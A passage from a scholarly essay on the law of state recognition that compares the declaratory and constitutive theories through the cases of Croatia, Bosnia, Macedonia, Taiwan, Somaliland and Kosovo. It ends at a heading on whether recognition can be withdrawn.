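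### Where governments departed from the advice

The Commission advised on four applications in January 1992. The last column of the table gives the date on which each republic became a state, according to the Commission's Opinion 11 of July 1993.

| Republic | Advice in January 1992 | EC recognition | UN admission | Statehood, according to Opinion 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | Conditions met | January 1992 | May 1992 | 8 October 1991 |
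| Croatia | Conditions met, except on minorities | January 1992 | May 1992 | 8 October 1991 |
| Bosnia | Not yet, because it had held no referendum | April 1992 | May 1992 | 6 March 1992 |
| Macedonia | Conditions met | 1993, under a provisional name | April 1993 | 17 November 1991 |
| Serbia and Montenegro | Did not apply | April 1996 | November 2000 | 27 April 1992 |

The Commission found that Croatia's new law on minorities did not include everything the draft convention required. EC governments still recognized Croatia four days later, and Germany had announced its decision in December, before the Commission had given any advice. One explanation for this leniency, Craven reports, is that the EC was demanding stronger guarantees from Croatia than many of its own members provided.

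The Commission's advice did not mention the more basic problem that Serb authorities were running about a third of Croatia independently of the government in Zagreb. The government recovered most of this land only in 1995, by force.

The EC followed the Commission's advice on Bosnia, at least formally. The Commission wanted proof that the population supported independence, so Bosnia held a referendum on 29 February and 1 March 1992. About 63 percent of the electorate voted in favor. Bosnian Serbs, who made up nearly a third of the population, boycotted the vote. The result showed majority support for independence, but not agreement among Bosnia's three main peoples (Muslims, Serbs and Croats) to live together in an independent state.

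Macedonia had the opposite experience from Croatia. The Commission found that it met every condition and that its name could not imply a territorial claim, since it had formally renounced all such claims. Greece still objected, and the other EC governments deferred to it. According to Vidmar, only Bulgaria, Turkey and Lithuania recognized Macedonia before the UN admitted it in April 1993 as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia".

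Macedonia's year-long wait for recognition is good evidence for the declaratory theory. It governed its own territory, no other state claimed that territory, and the reason for refusing recognition was unrelated to whether it was a state. In May 1992 EC ministers declared that they were willing to recognize "that State" once everyone accepted a name for it, wording that fits poorly with the constitutive view that only recognition could make it a state.

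### How much of Bosnia its government held

Hillgruber writes that Bosnia's recognized government controlled only "a very small part" of the country from the beginning. Vidmar says more cautiously that large parts were outside its control. Neither gives a percentage, and any figure for 6 April 1992, when the EC recognized Bosnia, would be doubtful because the front lines were still forming. Bosnian Serbs had proclaimed their own republic in January and already ran many of the districts where they were a majority, while Croat forces dominated much of western Herzegovina. Serb forces took several eastern towns, including Zvornik and Višegrad, only after recognition. By the end of the year they held roughly 70 percent of the country and were besieging Sarajevo, the capital.

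Hillgruber's description therefore fits the second half of 1992 better than the day of recognition. But even in April the government could not enforce its decisions in much of Bosnia, and it was losing territory.

### The Genocide Convention judgment

Bosnia sued the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia at the International Court of Justice on 20 March 1993, under the Genocide Convention. Yugoslavia argued that the two countries had not recognized each other, and that Bosnia had become independent unlawfully and so had never become a party to the Convention.

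In its judgment of 11 July 1996 the Court avoided the question of how Bosnia had become a state. It reasoned that the circumstances of Bosnia's independence mattered little, because the Convention was open to any member of the UN and the UN had admitted Bosnia. The Court did not ask how much territory the government had held in 1992. It mentioned 6 March 1992, the day Bosnia announced the referendum result, as the date of independence, and Vidmar takes this as confirming the Commission's date. That seems too strong, because the Court's ruling did not depend on the date. The Court said that Bosnia was in any event a party to the Convention by the day it sued.

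Hillgruber reads the judgment as accepting that a decision to admit a state binds every UN member. This fits both the collective version of the constitutive theory and the declaratory theory, because admission may prevent other members from disputing a state's status in court even if it did not create the state.

Milenko Kreća, the judge Yugoslavia had appointed for the case, wrote in dissent that recognizing Bosnia within its old administrative boundaries "represented the recognition of a non-existent State". Hillgruber cites this sentence to support his view that Bosnia lacked the usual features of a state, but he thinks recognition supplied its statehood through a legal fiction. If Kreća was right, recognition could not supply statehood, and the governments that recognized Bosnia were mistaken.

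### Hillgruber's theory of co-optation

Hillgruber explains these events by comparing the community of states to a body that chooses its new members. In his words, a state is "not born, but chosen". Individual governments choose it by recognizing it, and at first it is a state only for them. UN admission completes the process by making its statehood binding on all UN members.

Hillgruber applies the same test he applied to Rhodesia, whether a candidate state is able and willing to carry out its international obligations. Population, territory and effective government matter only because a state without them is unlikely to pass. Since existing states judge this for themselves, he denies that a new state has an enforceable right to recognition, even if it meets all the traditional criteria.

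Hillgruber offers two arguments from the Yugoslav case in addition to Bosnia's lack of control, one of them based on the guidelines. If EC governments had told an existing state to reorganize its constitution and give autonomy to its minorities, they would have interfered unlawfully in its internal affairs. They made such demands of Croatia, and nobody treated this as a violation. He concludes that Croatia did not yet have the rights of a state.

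This argument assumes that the EC was offering something that a state is entitled to. On the declaratory theory, the EC was offering public recognition, embassies and closer political ties, all of which are optional. A government can usually attach conditions to optional benefits without intervening unlawfully, and some lawyers read the guidelines this way. Hillgruber replies that the conditions have little to do with the law on diplomatic relations, but a government can refuse an embassy for almost any reason.

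His other argument is stronger. Until January 1992, EC governments treated the fighting in Croatia as a civil war within Yugoslavia. The German government wanted to recognize Croatia so that the prohibition on using force between states would apply. This makes sense only if it believed recognition would change the legal position. Some governments therefore acted on a constitutive view. The Commission later dated Croatia's statehood to October 1991, three months before EC recognition, so practice was not consistent.

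Bosnia fits Hillgruber's own standard badly, because its government was willing to carry out international obligations but hardly able to, since it could not govern most of the country. Hillgruber admits that existing states cannot easily waive the requirement of effectiveness, and certainly not permanently. He adds that because they had treated Bosnia as effective when it was not, they had to take over many of its responsibilities through the international regime that followed the 1995 Dayton peace agreement. But if existing states may choose a candidate that fails the central test, the test does not explain their choice, and the theory amounts to saying that a state is whatever existing states accept as one.

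He also has to account for Macedonia. He argues that EC governments had already recognized it in substance, because otherwise the territory would have belonged to nobody and outsiders could have invaded it. In his view, only diplomatic recognition was missing. As in his treatment of Rhodesia, he turns a refusal to recognize into a kind of recognition.

### Can the declaratory theory explain Bosnia?

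A declaratory theorist can say that recognition was premature. This works for Croatia only if control of two-thirds of the territory was too little, which is doubtful, since Croatia had a functioning government and army, and the UN had admitted Israel despite a territorial dispute. The reply is more plausible for Bosnia. But if Bosnia was not a state in 1992, the UN admitted an entity that did not qualify under Article 4 of its Charter, and the Security Council was wrong each time it affirmed Bosnia's sovereignty and territorial integrity during the war. Kreća could accept these conclusions, but hardly any government did.

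A better reply is that effectiveness matters less when the former sovereign has dissolved. Craven bases this argument on the usual contrast between secession and independence by consent. A seceding government must show a high degree of control to overcome the presumption in favor of its parent state, whereas the Congo, which had Belgium's consent, had to show very little. Craven suggests that if most of a federation's members leave at about the same time, the presumption disappears and each can become a state almost as easily as if the parent had consented. This fits Bosnia's case, since the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which emerged three weeks after the EC recognized Bosnia, consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro.

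The Commission held that Croatia became a state on 8 October 1991 but that Yugoslavia's dissolution began only on 29 November. On those dates, as Craven notes, Croatia seceded from a state that still existed, so the stricter standard for secession should have applied. Recognition also helped to bring about the dissolution that left Croatia without a parent state. Bosnia and Macedonia had been willing to consider a looser union that included both Serbia and Croatia, and Craven thinks their departure became inevitable once it was clear that Croatia would be recognized.

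Anyone who relies on the dissolution argument must also explain why the Bosnian Serb republic did not become a state. It held more territory than the government in Sarajevo, and Hillgruber thinks it met the traditional criteria. A declaratory theorist can answer that it depended on Belgrade and grew through force and mass expulsions, so it failed the tests of independence and lawful creation. The Commission had also advised in Opinion 2 that self-determination must not change the frontiers existing at independence unless the states concerned agree. Serbs in Bosnia and Croatia were entitled to minority rights, and perhaps to the nationality of their choice, but not to new borders. Pellet defends the rule on frontiers as indispensable to international stability, while Vidmar doubts that it applies outside decolonization.

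Recognition may also have helped to produce the facts it was supposed to acknowledge. After admitting Bosnia, the UN imposed sanctions on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, and the Dayton agreement eventually preserved Bosnia as a single state. Croatia built up the army that retook Krajina. These effects are consistent with the declaratory theory, under which recognition can help a government become effective. But they came too late to explain why Bosnia was a state in May 1992. They were also mixed. Carrington had warned in December 1991 that early recognition of Croatia could spread the war to Bosnia, and the Security Council kept its arms embargo on Bosnia even after Bosnia joined the UN.

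The declaratory theory can account for Bosnia's statehood only if it requires very little control where the parent state has disappeared. Alternatively, collective recognition may have made up for the missing control. Bosnia does not settle which explanation is right, because Yugoslavia's dissolution and Bosnia's recognition overlapped, much as Belgium's consent and the Congo's recognition had. Still, it is the strongest evidence so far that recognition can help to create a state. Craven dismisses the debate between the theories as rather sterile, but calls recognition "highly 'constitutive'" for Bosnia and perhaps for Croatia.

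### Vidmar: it depends on how the state was created

In his later article on the legal effects of recognition, Vidmar argues that these effects depend on how a state emerges. When a state emerges by consent and without any illegality, recognition only acknowledges it. When Czechoslovakia divided into two states in 1993, for example, nobody disputed either government's title, so there was nothing for recognition to settle. When a territory secedes without consent, or its creation is tainted by illegality, Vidmar thinks that collective recognition can have constitutive effects.

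A parent state claiming territorial integrity and a new government claiming independence may both have some control on the ground, and the Montevideo criteria do not establish which claim prevails. Other states can decide the outcome by granting or withholding recognition. Canada's Supreme Court took a similar view in 1998, when it advised that the ultimate success of a unilateral secession by Quebec would depend on international recognition.

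Vidmar's approach explains why Macedonia could be a state without recognition, while recognition may have been decisive for Bosnia's statehood. By early 1992 Macedonia faced no competing claim to its territory, whereas Bosnia's government faced one from the Serb republic within its borders and had little effective control with which to defeat it.

But the approach requires someone to decide how a state was created, and this was disputed in Yugoslavia. Serbia described the departures as secessions, while the departing republics described them as the break-up of the federation. The Commission agreed with the republics while Yugoslavia, by its own account, still existed. The EC had created the Commission, whose answer gave EC governments a legal basis for recognitions that some of them already wanted to grant. If the effect of recognition depends on how a state was created, governments that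 can decide this themselves keep much of the discretion that Vidmar's distinction seemed to limit.

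## Taiwan and Somaliland: effective government with little recognition

Taiwan's situation is the reverse of Bosnia's. Its government has controlled the island continuously for more than seventy years, yet only twelve states have formal relations with it. Under the declaratory theory it should be a state, while under the strict constitutive theory it should be one for those twelve at most. But Crawford, the best-known modern defender of the declaratory view, concluded that Taiwan is not a state, mainly because it had never clearly claimed to be one separate from China.

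### The Montevideo criteria applied to Taiwan

The Republic of China (ROC) governed mainland China until 1949, when it lost a civil war to the Communists, who founded the People's Republic of China (PRC). The ROC government retreated to Taiwan, which its troops had occupied after Japan's surrender in 1945.

Taiwan has about 23 million permanent residents, so it easily meets the population criterion. It also easily meets the criterion of effective government. It has its own army, courts, currency and taxes, and its voters have directly elected their president since 1996. The PRC has never governed the island. Taiwan relies on American weapons, but the United States claims no authority over it, so this reliance is not domination in Green's sense.

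Territory is more complicated, because Taiwan's government controls the territory but legal title to it is disputed. China ceded Taiwan and the nearby Penghu Islands to Japan in 1895. At Cairo in 1943, the British, American and Chinese leaders agreed that China should get them back. Japan gave up the islands in the San Francisco peace treaty of 1951, but the treaty did not say who would receive them. Peter Dutton, in *Talking Points*, a 2024 lecture on Taiwan and international law, says the Allies deliberately left this open because the Korean War had changed American policy. He concludes that title remains undetermined. The PRC argues that the Cairo and Potsdam declarations and Japan's surrender together amounted to a treaty returning Taiwan to China. Dutton finds this reasonable but not the best reading, since international law expects a treaty to transfer territory explicitly.

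The ROC also governs Kinmen and Matsu, small islands near the mainland coast that everyone accepts are Chinese, and Taiping, a South China Sea island that several governments claim. Taiwan still meets the territory criterion, which requires only control. A separate Taiwan is a secession from China if the PRC holds title to Taiwan, but if nobody holds title, there is no parent state to secede from. Taiwan's control is strong enough to satisfy even the stricter standard that Craven describes for secessions.

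The Global Taiwan Institute, a think tank in Washington, cited Taiwan's formal allies, then fourteen in number, as evidence that Taiwan meets the fourth criterion, the capacity to enter into relations. On that reading, the PRC could end Taiwan's statehood by winning over the remaining allies. If the criterion means independence, as Green prefers, Taiwan meets it regardless of how many allies it has.

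### Resolution 2758 and the loss of recognition

The ROC was a founding member of the United Nations, and it kept China's seat after 1949 despite having lost nearly all of China. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution recognized the PRC's delegates as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, the ROC's president. The United States and Japan voted against it because they wanted both governments to be represented, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan's status remains 'unsettled'*.

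The Assembly was choosing between two governments that claimed the same seat, not expelling a member state, which under the Charter would have required a recommendation from the Security Council. The resolution does not mention Taiwan or determine sovereignty over it. The PRC nevertheless says the resolution settled that Taiwan belongs to China, and the UN Secretariat relied on it in 2007 when it returned a membership application that Taiwan had submitted under the name Taiwan. This interpretation goes beyond the text, which decides which government represents China but not what territory China includes. However, the resolution did reject the ROC's claim to represent China, which the ROC was still making in 1971.

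Japan switched recognition to the PRC in 1972, and the United States did so on 1 January 1979. States that made this switch were changing which government they recognized as China's. Hardly any of them had ever recognized Taiwan as a separate state, so they had no such recognition to withdraw.

Nineteen more countries have switched recognition from Taiwan to Beijing since 2001, beginning with North Macedonia and ending with Nauru in 2024. Infobae's *18 países eligieron a China como socio económico y diplomático* (2026) lists them and describes a presentation circulated among Asian governments, according to which these countries have not received the trade and investment they expected. If they switched in the hope of investment, their decisions are weak evidence of whether Taiwan meets the criteria for statehood. This is a problem for moderate declaratory theorists, who treat recognition as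 evidence of statehood.

In November 2026 twelve countries still had formal ties with Taiwan, as Ben Blanchard reports in *Ties with Paraguay unaffected, Taiwan says after president resigns*. They are eleven UN members and the Holy See. China had sanctioned ministers from two of them, Paraguay and Belize, the month before. Honduras, which switched recognition to China in 2023, might return. Its president said during his campaign that he would reconsider the switch, but he had announced no decision by 30 November, according to The Rio Times' *Honduras Leader Asks Patience a Year On* (2026).

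Under the strict constitutive theory, any statehood Taiwan had in relation to Honduras ended when Honduras withdrew recognition in March 2023, and it could resume next year if Honduras restored recognition. Taiwan was governed the same way before and after the withdrawal, and Honduras could reverse its decision without any change there.

### Does a state have to claim to be one?

Crawford wrote in 2006 that Taiwan "still has not unequivocally asserted its separation from China" and that other states do not recognize it as distinct from China. Roth (2009), in *The Entity that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, quotes the passage to dispute it. Chen-En Sung, in *Has Taiwan Declared Independence?*, adds that Crawford concluded this after studying in detail Taiwan's constitution, laws, presidential statements and dealings with international organizations. Both the ROC and the PRC had long insisted that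 there was only one Chinese state. But Crawford also noticed that Taiwan was "edging towards formal separation".

The Montevideo Convention does not require an entity to claim statehood, but the requirement is sensible. Puntland, in northeastern Somalia, largely runs its own affairs but says it is part of Somalia. If effective government were enough, Puntland would be a state against its own wishes. The requirement is also compatible with the declaratory theory, because whether a government has claimed statehood is a fact that does not depend on other states' views.

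Yu-Jie Chen, in *Talking Points*, a 2025 lecture from the same series as Dutton's, replies that Crawford gave too much weight to formalities. Until 1991 the ROC kept in office a parliament that mainland voters had elected in 1947, so that the government could claim to represent all of China. Constitutional amendments in 1991 replaced that parliament with one elected only by people in Taiwan. The government also stopped treating the PRC as a rebellion. A 1992 law put the mainland outside the ROC's jurisdiction, and people from there cannot vote in Taiwan and are foreigners in everything but name. Yu-Jie Chen argues that these changes were large enough to create a new state in 1991. She admits that the constitution's text never gave up the mainland, but she finds nothing in the government's conduct since 1991 to suggest that it still believes the mainland is its territory.

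Taiwan's leaders have also made statements that are hard to reconcile with the existence of a single Chinese state. President Lee Teng-hui spoke of "special state-to-state relations" across the strait and said that Taiwan had no need to declare independence again. His successor, Chen Shui-bian, spoke of one country on each side. According to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025), the foreign ministry holds that the ROC and the PRC are two independent states, neither subordinate to the other. Ma Ying-jeou, president from 2008 to 2016, was the exception, holding that Taiwan was part of China and that "China" meant the ROC.

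The first reason Yu-Jie Chen gives for Taiwan not declaring independence is that the PRC would respond with missiles. A 2005 PRC law provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes. The procedure is also difficult, since three-quarters of legislators must be present to approve a change to the constitution, and half of all eligible voters must then support it in a referendum. Sung asks whether Crawford's threshold is unrealistically high for a government in this position.

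The argument that Taiwan's lack of a formal claim to statehood should not count against it if a threat of force prevents the claim has some merit. Otherwise, the state making the threat would control Taiwan's status. A treaty that a government signs under an unlawful threat of force is void under international law, and silence under threat might be disregarded in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because disregarding a coerced treaty leaves a country where it was before, while disregarding coerced silence means attributing to Taiwan a claim that it has chosen not to make formally.

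Taiwan's defenders also disagree about which state it is. Yu-Jie Chen dates the state from 1991. *An Unrecognized State in Foreign and International Courts* argues that the ROC has been a sovereign state since 1912 and that the PRC never replaced it. The *Taipei Times* article calls it legally untenable to treat today's ROC as the same state as the ROC of 1945. Christopher Carolan, in an older note in the *New York University Law Review*, thought that Taiwan was fully independent in form but still had to declare its independence. An outsider could reasonably find the claim to statehood equivocal. But Taiwan's government describes itself and the PRC as two independent states, which comes close to satisfying Crawford's condition, and his objection is weaker now than in 2006.

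Roth rejects the condition altogether. He thinks it encourages people in Taiwan to believe that a clearer declaration would be enough to make Taiwan a state. In his view, an entity has the rights of a state if other states, by their conduct, tacitly accept that it does. Some of their conduct toward Taiwan implies acceptance and some implies the opposite, so he calls its status indeterminate. His view resembles the collective version of the constitutive theory, except that what governments do matters as well as what they announce.

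### What Taiwan has without recognition

Other governments have given Taiwan many of the practical benefits of statehood while avoiding the word "state".

| Benefit | How Taiwan obtains it |
|---|---|
| Trade agreements | New Zealand and Singapore signed them in 2013 with Taiwan as a "separate customs territory" |
| Diplomatic contacts | More than fifty governments keep unofficial offices in Taiwan; the American one is legally a private nonprofit corporation |
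| World Trade Organization | A member since 2002, because the rules admit customs territories as well as states |
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation | A member since 1991 as "Chinese Taipei", in a forum of "economies" |
| Asian Development Bank | A founding member, which the bank now lists as "Taipei,China" |
| Access to US courts | The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 |

The Taiwan Relations Act is the most complete of these substitutes. When the United States switched recognition to Beijing, Congress provided that American laws referring to foreign countries, states or governments would also apply to Taiwan, despite the lack of recognition. The Act lets Taiwan sue and be sued, despite the usual bar on suits by unrecognized entities. It also protects Taiwan's property and keeps its earlier treaties with the United States in force.

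It can also make Taiwan answerable for its conduct. In 1984 gunmen acting on the orders of Taiwan's military intelligence chief killed Henry Liu, a writer critical of the government, at his home in California. His widow sued the ROC. A federal appeals court treated it as a foreign state, normally immune from suit, but in 1989 allowed the case to proceed under an exception to that immunity.

Without such a statute, courts have reached different results. In 2003 a Quebec court gave Taiwan's aviation authority immunity in a case about an air crash in Taipei, although Canada does not recognize Taiwan. In Japan, the ROC sued in 1967 to evict students from a dormitory it owned in Kyoto. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that the plaintiff was really the state of China, which the ROC had lost the power to represent in 1972.

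None of these rulings settles Taiwan's status in international law. The trade agreements and unofficial offices are also weak evidence of tacit recognition, because governments designed them to avoid recognition. Roth thinks Taiwan's case improves as it forms relationships that go beyond these limits and contradict the PRC's claim to control Taiwan's foreign affairs. The arrangements do show that a government can get much of what recognition usually brings with only a willing partner and a suitable name.

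These substitutes are also easy to lose. Unlike the basic rights of a state, most last only as long as other governments are willing to resist Beijing's pressure. In July 2026 Papua New Guinea announced that it was closing Taiwan's representative office there, a decision Beijing praised, according to Reuters' *China suppressing Taiwan ‘everywhere’, vice president says of PNG pressure* (2026). Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, while Ma's policies suited Beijing, and has not been invited since.

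### UN membership and the ban on force

Taiwan cannot join the United Nations while China has a veto. In September 2026, the UN ambassadors of five of Taiwan's allies asked the Secretary-General to include Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Allies call for Taiwan's inclusion in joint letter to United Nations* (2026). Dutton adds that Taiwan cannot have a judge on the International Court of Justice or belong to the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining.

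If Taiwan is a state, the UN Charter forbids China to attack it, because Article 2(4) prohibits force against "any state", not only against UN members. Dutton calls Taiwan a "declaratory state", and he agreed when his interviewer described this as a second-class status, under which customary law protects Taiwan but the Charter does not. That concedes too much, since Switzerland was hardly a second-class state before it joined the UN in 2002.

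The harder question is whether the ban on force protects Taiwan if it is not a state. The Global Taiwan Institute disputes the argument that the law on force does not apply because Taiwan is "not unquestionably a state". The PRC regards the use of force against Taiwan as an internal matter. Crawford disagreed, even though he denied Taiwan's statehood. He wrote that suppressing 23 million people by force could not be consistent with the Charter, so the strait had to count as a boundary under the law on force. Other lawyers reach the same result by arguing that a people seeking self-determination has its own protection from attack, or that the Charter forbids changing a territory's long-standing status by force.

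Practice gives Crawford's view some support. The Security Council called on Britain to put down Rhodesia's rebellion, but it has never asked China to do anything similar in Taiwan. Many governments that do not recognize Taiwan also insist on a peaceful settlement.

Taiwan's statehood would still matter in a war, because the right of collective self-defence allows states to help defend other states. Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an attack on a UN member, but the Security Council recommended military help for South Korea in 1950, four decades before South Korea joined the UN. If Taiwan is a state, the United States has a good legal basis for defending it. On Crawford's view, a Chinese attack would be unlawful, but it is much less clear that other states could lawfully send troops to resist it.

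### Somaliland, which has claimed statehood since 1991

Somaliland has declared independence, a step Taiwan has avoided. Formerly a British protectorate in northern Somalia, it became independent on 26 June 1960 and united with the formerly Italian south five days later. After a decade of rebellion against Siad Barre's dictatorship, in which the regime killed many thousands of its people, Somaliland declared on 18 May 1991 that it was leaving the union. An allAfrica article supporting recognition says more than 35 states recognized Somaliland in 1960 and argues that the union was never legally binding, because the two sides never enacted the same agreement.

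Mahemud Tekuya, in *Two Distinct Legal Regimes of State Recognition*, finds that Somaliland meets all four Montevideo criteria. He puts its population at more than 6.2 million and notes its army, police, currency and elections. He thinks Somaliland effectively controls a large area despite a territorial dispute with Puntland in the east. That is probably right, although Somaliland's army lost much of the eastern region of Sool to local forces in 2023.

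No UN member recognized Somaliland for 34 years after it declared independence. An explicit claim to statehood is therefore not enough to win recognition, even when combined with a fairly effective government. This supports Roth's warning to Taiwan and is consistent with Crawford's view that such a claim is necessary but not sufficient for statehood. Taiwan has made no such claim, yet it has much better access to courts, markets and international organizations than Somaliland, most likely because of its wealth.

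### What Israel's recognition changed

On 26 December 2025 Israel became the first UN member to recognize Somaliland. Israel said that Somaliland met the objective criteria for statehood in customary law, "as reflected in the Montevideo Convention". Somalia objected that the decision violated its sovereignty and territorial integrity, and the African Union (AU) said that the decision contradicted its fundamental principles. The Arab League and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation also criticized the decision.

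Somaliland opened an embassy in Jerusalem in June 2026, and the first Israeli ambassador presented his credentials in Hargeisa, Somaliland's capital, in late October, as JNS's *Israeli envoy becomes world’s first ambassador to Somaliland* (2026) reports. No other UN member had followed Israel in recognising Somaliland by early November, according to Africanews' *Israel’s first ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland* (2026), and the United States still treats the territory as part of Somalia.

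Under the declaratory theory, Israel's recognition of Somaliland brought embassies and cooperation but did not change Somaliland's status. If Somaliland was already a state, Israel was already obliged to respect its territory; if it was not, Israel recognized it prematurely and wronged Somalia. The first possibility is more plausible, because John Quincy Adams would have delayed recognition only while the parent state had some real prospect of winning, and Somalia has not governed Hargeisa since 1991.

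On the strict constitutive theory, Somaliland became a state on 26 December 2025, but only for Israel. Somaliland's president has left open the possibility of an Israeli military base there, though he said recently that there had been no talks about one. If Israel opened a base with the consent of Somaliland's government, then for Israel the base would be on the territory of a state that had invited it. For Somalia, Israeli troops would have entered Somali territory without permission. On the declaratory theory, only one of these positions can be correct. On the collective version of the constitutive theory, Somalia's position would be correct, since one recognition is presumably too few.

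Somaliland's leaders evidently worry that Israel could change its mind. After Israel's election in the autumn of 2026, Israeli sources assured them that a new government would not withdraw recognition, according to UA.News' *Ізраїль запевнив Сомаліленд у незмінності визнання*, which relays Israeli press reports. Under the declaratory theory, Somaliland would still be a state if Israel withdrew recognition, though it could lose an embassy and some desalination projects. This would understandably not reassure a government that only one UN member recognizes.

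### Are African states under a separate duty?

Tekuya argues that Israel was free to recognize Somaliland but that African states are not. He thinks the AU's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, binds its members to a regional doctrine of non-recognition. In his view, this doctrine is separate from the general duty that applied to Rhodesia and does not depend on any unlawful use of force. Article 4 of the Act commits members to "respect of borders existing on achievement of independence", and another provision makes defending members' territorial integrity an aim of the union. The rule about borders goes back to a 1964 resolution by African heads of state, who feared that colonial frontiers would otherwise cause endless wars.

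The Act does not expressly forbid members to recognize a new state, so the duty not to do so has to be inferred. Somaliland replies that the rule about borders supports its claim, because its frontier with the south was an international border when it became independent in 1960. An AU mission that visited in 2005 called its case historically unique. Somalia can answer that the two territories had already been one state for four years when African leaders adopted the rule.

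AU practice favors Somalia, though not decisively. African states accepted Eritrea in 1993 and South Sudan in 2011 after their parent states had agreed to their independence, and Somalia has not agreed to Somaliland's. But the Sahrawi Republic is also an AU member, although Morocco controls most of the territory it claims. The republic's supporters say its case is different because Western Sahara was a colony that never had the chance to decide its future. In 2024 Ethiopia signed a memorandum with Somaliland that, according to Somaliland's officials, would lead to recognition. Ethiopia evidently still considered the question open, though it later backed away under pressure from Somalia and its allies.

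The most defensible version of Tekuya's rule is that AU members may not recognize a breakaway part of another member without that member's consent, at least outside decolonization. Even under this rule, Somaliland could still be a state. A treaty can oblige Kenya to withhold recognition, just as a contract can oblige someone to keep quiet about a fact. On the declaratory theory, Kenya would still have to respect Somaliland's territory while refusing to call it a state.

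## Kosovo and Palestine: statehood when recognizing states disagree

Only one UN member recognizes Somaliland, so a defender of the collective version of the constitutive theory can dismiss its claim without saying how many recognitions would be enough. That question is harder to avoid for Kosovo, which about 110 of the 193 UN members recognize, and Palestine, which about 157 recognize. Neither belongs to the UN, and each has a permanent member of the Security Council among its opponents. Palestine has many more recognitions than Kosovo, but its government has far less control over its territory than Kosovo's government, which runs nearly all of its own.

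### Kosovo's declaration of independence

Kosovo was a Serbian province with a large ethnic Albanian majority. In 1999, during a war between Serbian forces and Albanian guerrillas, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks until the Serbian forces withdrew. The Security Council then adopted Resolution 1244, which placed Kosovo under a temporary UN administration. The resolution left Kosovo's final status open but reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty and territorial integrity.

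Serbia and Kosovo negotiated over Kosovo's status in 2006 and 2007 but reached no agreement. The UN's envoy, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, concluded in March 2007 that further talks were pointless and that "the only viable option" was independence under international supervision. The United States and five European governments drafted a Security Council resolution, then withdrew it when it became clear the Council would not adopt it.

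On 17 February 2008, 109 of the 120 members of Kosovo's assembly adopted a declaration of independence. The ten Serb members and one other stayed away. Serbia told the UN Secretary-General that the declaration had no legal effect in Serbia or in the international legal order. Costa Rica recognized Kosovo the same day, and the United States, Britain and France did so the next day, but Russia and China refused to recognize it.

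The European Union left each member to decide whether to recognize Kosovo, and 22 of the 27 now do. The exceptions are Spain, Cyprus, Greece, Romania and Slovakia, according to Albeu's *The five EU countries that do not recognize Kosovo*. All five appeal to international law, but some also have domestic reasons. Spain faces independence movements in Catalonia and the Basque Country, and Cyprus has a breakaway republic in its north. The five still receive Kosovo's ministers, and they did not block visa-free travel for its citizens. In November 2026 Kosovo's foreign minister met his Greek counterpart in Athens and again asked for recognition.

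Kosovo has about 1.6 million people and a well-defined territory, so any doubt about the Montevideo criteria concerns its government. Serbia long paid for separate public institutions in the mainly Serb north. Until September 2012 an international official had the final say on how Kosovo carried out the Ahtisaari plan, and NATO-led troops are still there. Someone applying the criteria strictly could therefore deny that Kosovo was independent in 2008, but that argument is less convincing now. Serbia claims Kosovo but has no control there. Ivica Dačić, then Serbia's prime minister, admitted in 2013 that neither Serbia's president nor its police could go to Kosovo.

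Kosovo's origin is also open to challenge, because the Security Council had not authorized the bombing that removed Serbian forces. If unlawful force can prevent statehood, as it arguably did for northern Cyprus, Serbia has an argument against Kosovo's statehood. But nine years of UN administration separated the bombing from the declaration of independence, and the Council has never condemned that declaration as it did Rhodesia's.

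### What the Court decided in 2010

In October 2008 the General Assembly voted 77 to 6, with 74 abstentions, to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on whether the declaration of independence by Kosovo's provisional institutions was "in accordance with international law". Serbia, the resolution's only sponsor, had proposed the question.

The International Court of Justice (2010) called this question "narrow and specific". It noted that the Assembly had not asked whether Kosovo had achieved statehood or about the legal effect of recognition by other states. When UN bodies had wanted to know the legal consequences of an act, as in the Namibia case, they had asked explicitly. The Court had reformulated badly drafted questions before but saw no reason to do so here.

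The International Court of Justice then read "in accordance with" to mean "not prohibited by". Canada's Supreme Court had faced a different question, whether international law gave Quebec a *right* to secede unilaterally. The International Court pointed out that an act can be lawful without being the exercise of a right. Nor does a lawful declaration of independence by itself make a territory a state.

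The question was mostly easy to answer when read this way. Since the eighteenth century, many peoples had declared independence over the objections of their parent states. Only some of these declarations led to new states, but the Court found no sign that governments generally considered the act of declaring independence illegal. Serbia's supporters argued that the principle of territorial integrity implicitly prohibited such declarations. The Court replied that this principle applies only between states, so it did not bind the people who made the declaration.

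Resolution 1244 was more difficult because it had created a special legal order for Kosovo. The provisional institutions had only the powers that the UN administration gave them, which did not include foreign relations. Between 2002 and 2005, the UN's representative had objected that several of the assembly's moves toward independence exceeded its powers. If the assembly issued the declaration, that too seemed to exceed its powers.

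The Court decided that the assembly had not issued the declaration. In its view, those present had acted as representatives of the people of Kosovo, outside the interim system. It noted that the Albanian original did not mention the assembly, that Kosovo's president signed although he was not a member, that nobody sent the declaration to the official gazette, and that the UN's representative did not object. This part of the opinion is strained, because the assembly's president and the prime minister had both referred to the assembly when they opened the meeting, and the Secretary-General had reported that the assembly adopted the declaration. The finding allowed the Court to conclude, by ten votes to four, that the declaration violated neither general international law nor Resolution 1244.

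The Court also declined to decide whether a badly treated part of a population has a right to secede ("remedial secession"). The participating governments disagreed sharply about whether such a right exists and whether it would cover Kosovo. Judge Bruno Simma voted with the majority but criticized it for treating everything that international law does not prohibit as permitted. He thought the Court should have considered whether the law might be deliberately neutral or silent on some acts.

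Albeu reports that Kosovo's foreign ministry still cites the opinion in its talks with the five EU governments. The opinion is not binding, and it shows only that declaring independence was not illegal, not that the declaration succeeded. The Court even described the UN administration as temporarily suspending Serbia's authority, under a "continuing sovereignty" that Serbia had kept in 1999. Nobody asked the Court whether Serbia has lost that sovereignty since.

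### Can a government take recognition back?

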